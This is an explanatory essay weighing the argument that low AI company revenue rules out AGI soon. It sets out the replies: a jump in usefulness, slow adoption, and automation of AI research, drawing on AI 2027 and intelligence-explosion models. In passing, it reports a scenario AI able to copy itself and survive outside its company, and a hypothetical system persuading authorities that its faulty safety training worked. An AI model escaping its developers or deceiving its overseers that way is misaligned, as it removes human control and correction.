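# Replies to the low-revenue argument against short AGI timelines

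## The argument from low AI revenue and the steps its critics reject

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. People with short timelines think it will probably arrive within a few years, while those with long timelines think it will take much longer, perhaps decades.

The low-revenue argument is a common argument against short AGI timelines. It holds that if AI could do what an office worker does, businesses would pay a great deal for it, and the companies that sell it would earn far more than they do, so AGI can't be close. The argument relies on revenue because it is harder to inflate than test scores. AI models' scores have risen fast, but test questions are much tidier than jobs, so it is hard to tell what a high score means for real work.

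Most figures in the debate are for annualized revenue, which is the last month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that takes in $1 billion in August has an annualized revenue of $12 billion, whatever it earns over the calendar year. The two numbers can be far apart for a fast-growing company. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $5 billion at the start of 2025 and $13 billion that August. Gross domestic product is a slower and noisier sign than company revenue, because statisticians publish it late and revise it afterwards, and because the whole generative AI market is only about a thousandth of the world economy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites a figure of nearly $200 billion a year for that market.

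### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. AI able to do most knowledge work would quickly earn a large share of the wages that people now get for it.
2. AI companies earn a tiny fraction of those wages.
3. So today's AI is far from able to do most knowledge work.
4. The remaining progress will be gradual, and it will show in revenue years ahead of AGI.
5. So AGI is not a few years away.

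Anyone who accepts the two premises in steps 1 to 3 has to accept their conclusion about what AI can do today. Step 4 is about how AI will develop from here, and no revenue figure for a single year can establish it. A person could be certain that the AI of 2025 couldn't do an accountant's job and still have no idea whether the AI of 2028 could.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave one of the fuller versions of the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By AGI he means AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, so he argues that if models were at AGI level, people would gladly spend trillions a year on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Actual revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", which he attributes to the models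 being nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

The ratio is easy to check. In early November 2025 Ma (2025) gave OpenAI's reported annual revenue as $13 billion, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to an interviewer who quoted that figure that the company was doing well above it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended the year at an annualized $9 billion, according to You and Bye. About $20 billion is therefore a fair round figure for the leading companies when Patel wrote, if anything a little low. Against a cautious $20 trillion of wages:

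$20 billion ÷ $20 trillion = 1/1,000

That is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while Patel gives four. At the same revenue, four would require a wage bill of $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

Neither the slip nor a more obvious worry about pricing does much harm to his case. AI companies would never collect the full wage, because competition would push prices down and customers would keep much of the saving. But even if AI did only half of all knowledge work and sold at a tenth of the human price, it would bring in $1 trillion a year (half of $20 trillion, divided by ten), or fifty times what the companies were earning.

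### Patel's defence of the first step

In 2025, a popular explanation for this wide gap was that new technology spreads slowly because firms have to buy it, reorganize around it and train their staff. On this account, the models could already be worth far more than they earn. Patel calls this explanation "cope", a way to avoid concluding that the models lack the abilities needed to create broad economic value.

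Patel starts with a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled, enterprising immigrants integrate into a new economy almost immediately, and AGI would by definition be able to do whatever makes that possible. Patel thinks AGI would have an easier time than a human recruit, since it could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive, whereas a firm could start another copy of a model it had already vetted. Companies hire people all the time despite these drawbacks, so AI labour that was really equivalent to human labour should spread even faster.

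Patel thought the models lacked the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why human workers are valuable. Nobody has to build them a separate training programme for each lab's way of preparing slides or for each new small task. A job involves perhaps a hundred such tasks a day, and they change daily.

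Patel also finds evidence in how the AI companies spend their money. They were paying for environments in which models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this expense would be pointless if models were about to learn such things by themselves. He accepts the objection that teaching models to use browsers and other common tools once, in training, is cheaper than teaching them again for every customer, but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company.

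This is a good defence of step 1 for full AGI, but a weaker one for anything short of that. The immigrant can take over a whole job, including the parts nobody wrote down. If a model can do only four-fifths of the job, the firm has to split up the work, decide who checks the output, and find someone to do the rest. Firms could be slow to adopt such a model even if it were very capable. So low revenue is strong evidence that the AI of 2025 was not a complete substitute for knowledge workers, but much weaker evidence about how far short it fell.

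### From present ability to a forecast

Patel supports step 4 mainly with a pattern in his own past judgements. If someone in 2020 had shown him Gemini 3, Google's model of late 2025, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, but it could not. Researchers kept overcoming what he had thought were the last obstacles, such as general understanding and reasoning, and each time more obstacles remained. He expects this pattern to continue, and predicts that by 2030 the companies will have made real progress on continual learning (learning from experience after training) and will have revenue in the hundreds of billions, but will not have automated all knowledge work. He put human-level continual learning another five to ten years off, and AGI within "the next decade or two".

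He also expects no sudden break, because he thinks continual learning will arrive gradually. In his view, one company will get a first version working, its rivals will see roughly how it was done and copy it within months, and the ability will improve from there.

How long it would take to close this gap depends on the growth rate, which the ratio leaves out. Epoch AI fitted simple exponential trends to the two companies' revenue, using mostly press reports, and found growth of about 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times a year for Anthropic. Even at the lower rate, $20 billion becomes $1 trillion in a little over three years and passes $20 trillion in under six. Perfectly smooth growth could therefore bring the companies to AGI-like revenue around 2030. Step 5 also requires expecting growth to slow down. Patel's forecast includes such a slowdown, since going from $20 billion to, say,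 $300 billion in four years means roughly doubling each year.

That expectation was reasonable at the time. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue extremely rarely keep growing by over 100% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves reportedly planning for slower growth in 2026, about 2.2 times for OpenAI and at most four times for Anthropic. Still, the expectation is an assumption about the future, and the evidence for it comes from companies whose products don't keep gaining new abilities.

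Patel himself loosens step 4 in one passage. He observes that people differ enormously in how much value they add, and that in knowledge work a disproportionate share comes from the very best. Comparing a model with the median worker will therefore overstate what it can earn. But he adds that when models do match the top performers, the effect "might be quite explosive". If so, AI revenue could look unremarkable in the years just before that point.

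### Which step each reply rejects

People who expect AGI soon have two main replies, and both can accept everything up to step 3. One is that an AI's usefulness can increase suddenly. An AI agent that fails at some essential part of a job may be worth little to an employer until an improvement fixes that failure, and may then be worth a salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that economic value might come late. If he is right, revenue can stay low until shortly before AGI and not give the warning described in step 4.

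The other reply is that AI companies can automate their own research first. For that they need AI that is good at writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next, but it doesn't have to be good at accountancy or sales. Such AI could speed up the development of better AI while most of the economy carried on as before, and the large revenues would come at the end. Patel rejected this reply in the same essay. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would find the method for AGI, which people had failed to do for most of a century. He added that a company close to automating its researchers would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

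The slow-adoption reply differs from the other two because it rejects step 1. On this view, low revenue is weak evidence about what AI can do even now. The three replies are easy to confuse because they all conclude that revenue will come later, but different facts would count against them. A study showing that firms adopt capable AI within weeks would weaken the slow-adoption reply but not the other two.

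A critic can hold more than one of these positions. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a forum post, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in over 95% of economic activity. It argues that slow adoption need not mean slow progress, provided that whatever holds firms back does not also hold back AI development. It also gives a warning that supports Patel's view. If inertia keeps firms from using AI, this may be a sign that the AI is not very flexible, since a flexible worker adapts to other people's habits.

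Replies to the argument are quickly mixed together, as a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows. A commenter noted that Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027 and OpenAI expected around $100–120 billion in 2029, while Microsoft's revenue was already about $250 billion a year. Headlines about "AGI by 2027" had led the commenter to expect something much scarier than $34.5 billion. The commenter allowed that deployment takes time and that companies can't capture all the value they create, but did not address whether revenue must rise before AGI or could rise after it.

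Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave the answer in *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, the forum's collection of his posts. He expected revenue to keep growing two to four times a year, mostly from a few areas such as programming, without widespread automation. AI might then begin to help with AI research. The companies would turn most of their computing power to that for a while, perhaps reach AGI without selling much more, and see revenue explode afterwards. This is the research reply. Todd also said that revenue could accelerate once agents start to work, which is closer to a jump in usefulness. He expected revenue to lag well behind capability in general, which is slow adoption or something near it.

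Todd conceded that OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion in revenue for 2029 was harder to reconcile with AGI arriving soon, and suggested that the company kept the figure down because investors wouldn't believe a higher one. Yarrow Bouchard asked whether OpenAI was then telling the truth when it said AGI would come soon and lying when it said it would not. Todd replied that he didn't especially trust the company on either claim. Bouchard had found a real weakness in the remark about investors, but the research reply would hold even if every company forecast were sincere.

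People often used forecasts like these as a benchmark that spring. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on “AI 2027”*, called the scenario's revenue path implausible because it had the leading company earning $140 billion in 2027, more than OpenAI was forecasting for 2029. AI revenue has risen steeply since, and by the end of July 2026 Anthropic alone had reportedly reached an annualized $65 billion, nearly twice what the forum commenter had quoted for 2027.

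The same premises can also yield the opposite conclusion. In *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously*, Thomas Larsen (2026) accepts that AGI and very large revenue go together, and supposes that the leading company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. He notes that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year to $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. Larsen doubts that the growth will last. One commenter compared the extrapolation to predicting that a puppy will become a giant because it doubled in size in a few weeks. The commenter argued that nobody would predict $10 trillion of revenue without already expecting AGI, so the prediction adds no separate evidence for it. The objection also applies to step 4, because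 anyone who predicts modest revenue for 2030 has already assumed that AI will improve slowly, or at least that it won't become much more useful all at once.

Whether step 1 holds also depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means the automation of 95% of jobs, as it does for Patel, step 1 is close to true by definition. Larsen defines AGI as the point at which removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the humans would. Step 1 is an open question on that definition, because a company could pass that point while using its best AI mainly for its own research and having few paying customers for it. Larsen sets his lower limit for revenue at $100 billion because he thinks AGI in 2026 is unlikely, not because AGI would economically require that much.

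## Why economic value could arrive late or in a jump

The idea that AI's economic value could come late predates most of the revenue now being debated. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo sometimes heard an early version of the low-revenue argument. People argued that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already have massive economic applications and be adding at least a little to world growth. Kokotajlo replied in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that growth is a poor guide to how close powerful AI is.

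### Growth as a delayed effect

Kokotajlo argues that AI abilities cause growth only after a lag, because firms first have to design products, build factories and push past established competitors. He likens predicting AI from GDP trends to predicting future fossil fuel use from global temperature trends.

Kokotajlo wants to predict the point of no return, when people lose most of their power to reduce the risks from AI. It could come well before an AI controls anything important, for example if a dangerous system convinces the authorities that its faulty safety training worked. Like economic value, the point of no return lags behind AI abilities, but it may depend on different abilities and the lag may be shorter. So either could come first, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to come together.

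He also sketches what he calls a fork argument. If the important AI skills are closely related and arrive together, AI goes from doing nothing important to doing everything, at first badly and expensively and then well and cheaply, and growth speeds up too late to serve as a warning. If the skills arrive separately, the ones that speed up the economy could come before or after the ones that lead to the point of no return, so growth is still an unreliable signal. This second case is a weaker reply to the low-revenue argument, which is based on the lack of early sales, because companies can probably sell some skills early if they arrive one at a time.

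Several of his scenarios would hold down revenue as well as growth. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant AI strategist, but no firm would pay that to automate its payroll. Rival superpowers might hoard their best AI, so that most of the world's good AI research is not for sale. There could also be a "sonic boom" in research tools, where AI speeds up research so much that by the time one set of inventions has pushed growth above its usual 3% a year, researchers have already made a series of better ones, including at least one that is dangerous.

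Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. It also fits GDP better than revenue, because Spain was already shipping home large amounts of American silver in the sixteenth century. Anyone watching the conquerors' income would have noticed the change long before it appeared in world output.

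Kokotajlo says his arguments "aren't conclusive". The point of no return could come just as economic growth picks up, or years afterwards. He needs to show only that the two are loosely and unreliably linked.

Kokotajlo's claim about GDP and the point of no return doesn't by itself answer the low-revenue argument, which is about company revenue and AGI. In one of his scenarios, weaker AI systems are already "incredibly profitable" and everyone is alarmed about AI while the world economy is still growing at 3% a year. Growth later jumps to 300% a year, but someone watching revenue would have had plenty of warning before that jump. He also agrees that the valuation of AI companies would be a significantly better measure than GDP.

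Another objection he considers is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30% of human tasks, and that AI that capable could plausibly cause a point of no return too. This is a reasonable answer about growth, but revenue would rise much sooner. Automating only 3% of the $20 trillion of knowledge work at a tenth of the human price would bring in $60 billion a year.

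### Capability, usefulness and revenue

For revenue to stay low until shortly before AGI, something has to change quickly near the end. This could happen in three ways, and only the first would have to show up in test scores. A new method could make AI capability improve far faster than before. Capability could instead improve smoothly, but AI could suddenly become more useful when it crosses a threshold at which customers can rely on it. Or revenue alone could jump, if firms have been slow to adopt AI that was already useful and then catch up all at once.

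Smooth progress can produce a jump in usefulness. Suppose an AI agent has to complete a 20-step job, any error ruins the job, and errors at different steps are independent. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the job with probability *p*²⁰. The table also includes a shorter and a longer job.

| Reliability per step | 5-step job | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
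| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The error rate in each row is a tenth of that in the row above. An employer who needs the 20-step job to succeed four times out of five would have no use for an agent that is 90% reliable per step, but would pay for one that is 99% reliable. The next tenfold cut in errors raises the job's success rate by much less.

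But the change is more gradual than it looks in the table. Halfway between the first two rows, with about 3% of steps going wrong, the agent completes the 20-step job 53% of the time. If it takes two years to cut errors tenfold, the improvement is spread over those two years. Agents also become reliable at short jobs before long ones, so total revenue should rise more smoothly than revenue from any single kind of job.

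Better error correction could help with jobs of every length at once. An agent that makes errors in 10% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors is as good as one that gets 99% of steps right. If developers found a cheap way to teach agents to do this, agents could become reliable enough for many jobs within a short time.

### Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made improvements of this kind central to his forecast that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with two trends: the computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, these trends would add four orders of magnitude over four years, equivalent to 10,000 times as much computing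 power. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was about five orders of magnitude, which would require at least one of the trends to speed up. He compared this to the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and GPT-4, which did well in school exams.

The third part of his forecast is unhobbling, which he calls the hardest to quantify. It covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, a model does much worse on a maths problem when it has to answer instantly than when it can work step by step. Training on human feedback, access to tools and room for longer documents also count. The evaluation group METR provided some of his better evidence, because it compared systems built on the same underlying model. The basic version of GPT-4 completed 5% of METR's agent tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%,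 and later training and tools raised this to nearly 40%.

Aschenbrenner thought three more changes would turn a chatbot into a drop-in remote worker, an agent that a firm could hire much like a new employee. It would need to absorb the company's documents and message history, since even a smart new employee is not much use without that context. It would have to keep working on a problem for the equivalent of weeks or months, whereas the models of 2024 managed a few minutes. And it would have to use a computer as people do, including joining calls and sending emails.

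He argues that models weaker than the drop-in worker require a lot of "schlep", the tedious work of changing a firm's procedures and building software around the models, while the drop-in worker needs far less. If the schlep takes longer than the unhobbling, he says, firms will still be integrating the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrives, and "the jump in economic value generated could be somewhat discontinuous".

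Suppose a bank needs five years to reorganize its work around chatbots, and the drop-in worker arrives after three. The bank would never have got the full value out of chatbots, and its spending on AI would rise sharply in the third or fourth year. If the drop-in worker took ten years to arrive, the bank would already have finished reorganizing, and its spending would rise in two smaller steps.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner calls the speed of adoption a big uncertainty and says only that there may be "some discontinuity", depending on how quickly unhobbling goes. He also calls the effect a sonic boom, though in Kokotajlo's version research tools outpace the economy.

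The passage is compatible with Patel's view that firms would adopt real AGI quickly, since Aschenbrenner expects slow adoption only for the weaker models that come before the drop-in worker. He and Patel disagree mainly about how soon that worker will arrive.

### The case for a gradual rise

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will visibly transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is also worth a great deal. He expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so what he calls slow takeoff would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

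Christiano's best objection to Kokotajlo comes from a conversation between them, which Kokotajlo described in a comment reviewing his own essay under the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Christiano expected AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies would have time to deploy each generation, and speed up the economy with it, in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but didn't change his mind, and by the time of his review he thought the point of no return would probably come before growth sped up.

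If Christiano is right, neither version of the sonic boom happens, because both depend on adoption being slower than invention. His point is strongest for software, where a company can give millions of existing customers a better model overnight. It is weaker for work that depends on new factories or legal approval, or that requires a firm to reorganize before it gains much.

Sales so far are also evidence against a jump from almost nothing, because the leading AI companies were already earning billions in 2025 from models that couldn't take over most jobs. Aschenbrenner expected much more revenue from such models. He suggested that a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paid subscribers might pay $100 a month for an AI assistant that saved them a few hours, which would bring in $140 billion a year without any drop-in workers. Revenue could still jump when drop-in workers arrived, but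 from a high level, and the years before would not look like a commercial failure.

Another weakness of the unhobbling idea is that it is hard to refute, because almost anything a model can't do can be described as an ability that is present but blocked. For example, Aschenbrenner lists the lack of long-term memory among the things that hobble models, and hoped that giving them very long documents to read would solve much of the problem. Patel treats much the same failing as the lack of a basic ability, and calling it a hobble doesn't show that it will be easy to fix.

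METR's comparison avoids this problem because the underlying model stayed the same while the success rate rose. It shows that unhobbling can produce large gains, but it can't show that unhobbling would also unlock a particular missing ability, such as working unsupervised for a month. Aschenbrenner also acknowledges that unhobbling might stall, leaving the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

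### His revenue forecasts and the 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner did not predict low revenue before AGI, despite the schlep passage. Reports had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, a doubling every six months. He extended the trend to about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025, and suggested that a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. These dates were slightly ahead of the trend, since doubling every six months from $2 billion gives $10 billion in April 2025 and $100 billion around December 2026.

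OpenAI passed $10 billion between the start of 2025 and August, probably a few months later than he had said. The $100 billion forecast did worse. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation from March, calls revenue "his clearest miss" and gives $60 billion as the most generous figure. One reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two wasn't that bad, especially with some months to go. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also found revenue well behind the forecast, citing reports from that spring of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. Both evaluations relied heavily on Claude for research.

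According to the scorecard, computing power and algorithms were on his trend and investment had run ahead of it. Slow adoption could explain why revenue fell behind while these inputs did not, but so could models that were less useful than he had expected. The revenue shortfall also shrank quickly over the following months as Anthropic's revenue climbed.

Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, and gave its investors a new forecast in a letter dated 24 November 2026. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that Aschenbrenner expects most of today's companies to lose their value on the way to superintelligence. He also disclosed in the letter that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, though it was still up 88.5% for the year to September. The Economist says in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s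 letter is wacky—and important* (2026) that the letter sums up how far the views of Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged.

The letter predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together pass $1 trillion in annualized revenue by the end of 2027, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评*, 2026). This would take roughly sevenfold growth in about a year. Aschenbrenner describes two ways to get there. AI could spread widely through white-collar work, which employers worldwide pay about $30 trillion a year for, or 50,000 corporate customers could each spend about $20 million a year on Claude. What he calls a naive model gives $6.3 trillion, or about $2 trillion after allowing for slow adoption by firms. So he still expects schlep to reduce revenue substantially, but no longer expects it to keep revenue modest until the end.

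He has a large financial interest in people believing this. Anthropic is his fund's biggest private holding, and Phoenix reports that the investment has risen about 14.8 times since early 2025. Even before the fund's losses, Fortune's *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (2025) reported that some people saw him as a rare genius, while others, including several former OpenAI colleagues, thought he was a lucky novice selling hype. The losses are weak evidence about whether his revenue forecast is right, because a temporary fall in prices can ruin a fund that borrows heavily.

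In the letter, enormous revenue comes before full superintelligence. This order is closer to what Christiano expects than to what Kokotajlo thought likely. The timetable depends on AI speeding up AI research. Aschenbrenner expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027, but he concedes that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data.

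## Automating AI research before the rest of the economy

Aschenbrenner's timetable relies on the other main reply to the low-revenue argument, which is that an AI company can automate its own research before it sells the result. In *Situational Awareness* he had already imagined a company running millions of automated researchers day and night, and thought they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain how a company could run so many. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained a leading model in early 2025 could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They expected this number to rise to many millions within a few years. But the first AI to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation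 to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its AIs to be especially good at AI research. They measure the effect with an AI progress multiplier, where 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

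| Date in the scenario | Best AI inside OpenBrain | Multiplier | Best AI that OpenBrain sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a good coder under close management | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than the best human coders | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 | Agent-1 |
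| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain automates coding first because a computer can check code and the company has plenty of its own code to train on. Research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run, is harder to train because results take longer and there is less data. In January 2027, Agent-2 matches only the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists in research taste. By March the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but they only quadruple the pace of research because coding is no longer the bottleneck.

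OpenBrain then uses automated coding to build exercises that train the AI's weaker skills. In one exercise, a thousand copies of the AI get a few hundred chips and a research problem to solve together. By June most of the human researchers have nothing useful to add, although research would still slow by half without the humans. The automated researchers find ways for AI to learn with much less computation, which leads to Agent-4. General ability comes last, in December, when an AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. So in this story, AIs that still learn poorly do much of the research that solves the learning problem, which Patel considered the main obstacle.

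The multipliers apply only to improvements in algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its normal speed. They therefore estimate that a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace of progress and a multiplier of 10 makes it about five times as fast.

The scenario's dates are on the early side of its authors' forecasts. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for general readers, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team thinks of it as an 80th-percentile fast case.

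### What OpenBrain's customers see

OpenBrain does not sell Agent-2 for the first six months. Its safety team finds that the model might be able to copy itself and survive outside the company, and managers want to concentrate on internal research anyway. Officially, only about 200 employees and 50 government officials know everything the model can do. In July, after rivals release models nearly as good as OpenBrain's January coding model, the company releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3 that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. For the six months before that release, anyone judging AI by OpenBrain's products would have been judging a model from the previous year.

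OpenBrain still earns substantial revenue in the scenario. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by the AI Futures Project, projects revenue of $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. The share of OpenBrain's computing power that serves customers falls from 30% in 2025 to 13% at the end of 2027, but its total computing power grows so fast that the amount serving customers still rises each year.

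Somebody watching OpenBrain's revenue would therefore see it triple every year and have good reason to take AI seriously, but they would have trouble seeing that 2027 was the decisive year. Revenue of $140 billion is only 0.7% of the $20 trillion that knowledge workers earn, so comparing the two would still suggest in 2027 that AGI was far away.

The scenario's revenue is somewhat hard to reconcile with its product releases. *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on parts of the scenario, found that OpenAI could reach about $100 billion in annualized revenue by mid-2027 only through a huge new business in agents. Agent revenue would have to grow 125-fold in about two years, from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, and make up two-thirds of the total. But OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini only in July 2027. If its revenue followed this path, businesses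 would by then have to be spending tens of billions of dollars on agents of the Agent-1 generation, which the scenario compares to a scatterbrained employee.

### What faster coding can achieve

Coding is only part of AI research, so making it faster has a limited effect. Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of research time and AI makes it *u* times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by:

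1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*u*)

If coding takes 40% of research time and becomes ten times as fast, research becomes 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would remain.

By this formula, faster coding alone could produce Agent-3's fourfold speed-up only if coding took up at least three-quarters of research time, which seems like a lot. The formula leaves out the benefit that researchers who can code faster can also change what they do, for example by trying ten versions of an idea instead of one. Agent-3 also helps with more than coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the figure of 4 their "uncertain best guess", and the formula gives some reason to think it is high for a company that has automated little besides coding.

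Automating the remaining tasks matters more than making coding still faster. If *s* rises to 95% and AI does that share of the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 6.9. The remaining 5%, which only people can do, would then take up about a third of the time.

### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Once AI can do all of AI research, a feedback loop becomes possible. Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which then improve the software again. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating in this way without more computing hardware. The easiest improvements come first, however, so later ones take more effort, which works against this acceleration.

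Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the company also has twice as much automated research effort per month, because it can run twice as many researchers on its chips. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the last:

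- At *r* = 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates.
- At *r* = 1, every doubling takes equally long.
- At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software's efficiency currently doubles about every six months. Their rough guess is that a doubling would take a month or two once companies have fully automated AI research. If the first doubling takes two months, a roughly thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about a year at *r* = 1.25 and about four years at *r* = 0.8.

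Progress could still be very fast for a while at the lower value. The first five doublings would take about 15 months, compared with two and a half years at today's pace. So even if *r* is below 1, which rules out runaway acceleration in this model, AI could still improve much faster than customers could adopt it.

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which implies that *r* is above 1. Epoch AI had also estimated *r* for several kinds of software and concluded that an explosion was about as likely as not if research effort was the only thing that mattered.

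### The shortage of computing power for experiments

AI progress probably depends on computing power as well as research effort, because AI researchers learn most of what they know from experiments, which need chips. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett point out that computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three to four times a year. If larger experiments caused part of the efficiency gains, an estimate of *r* that credits researchers with all of them would be too high, and would overstate what extra researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

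How much this matters depends on how easily good thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is lower when one input is harder to replace with another. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 0.7 means that unlimited thinking can make research only about five times as productive if thinking and experiments count equally at the start. If thinking counts for 80%, the limit is over 40 times. Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett admit, so the result could be a modest speed-up or something close to the scenario's multiplier of 50.

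People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can get more out of each chip. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. Eth and Davidson similarly point out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs. Each new model takes months to train, but they think more efficient training could shorten that time.

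Kokotajlo and colleagues do include the shortage of chips. In September 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, but they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold because there aren't enough chips for their experiments. OpenBrain also shifts computing power to experiments, whose share rises in the supplement from 6% in 2026 to 35% at the end of 2027. Since the total nearly quadruples over the same period, experiments get about 22 times as much. So AI 2027 does not depend on a pure software intelligence explosion, and OpenBrain needs to keep acquiring chips.

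### Whether other jobs would come first

Erdil and Barnett also object to the order of events, arguing that research takes much more than abstract reasoning. A researcher has to pursue a complicated project for months, work with other people and use many kinds of software. AI that can do all this could also do most other jobs, so they expect companies to automate a large part of ordinary work before AI fully takes over research. In that case revenue would rise first, as step 4 of the low-revenue argument requires.

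Their main evidence is about research in general. They judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. But many of the other eight involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue or using laboratory equipment, none of which AI researchers do. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against AI soon replacing biologists than against it soon replacing people who work entirely on computers. The need to stay coherent through a long project does apply to AI research, though.

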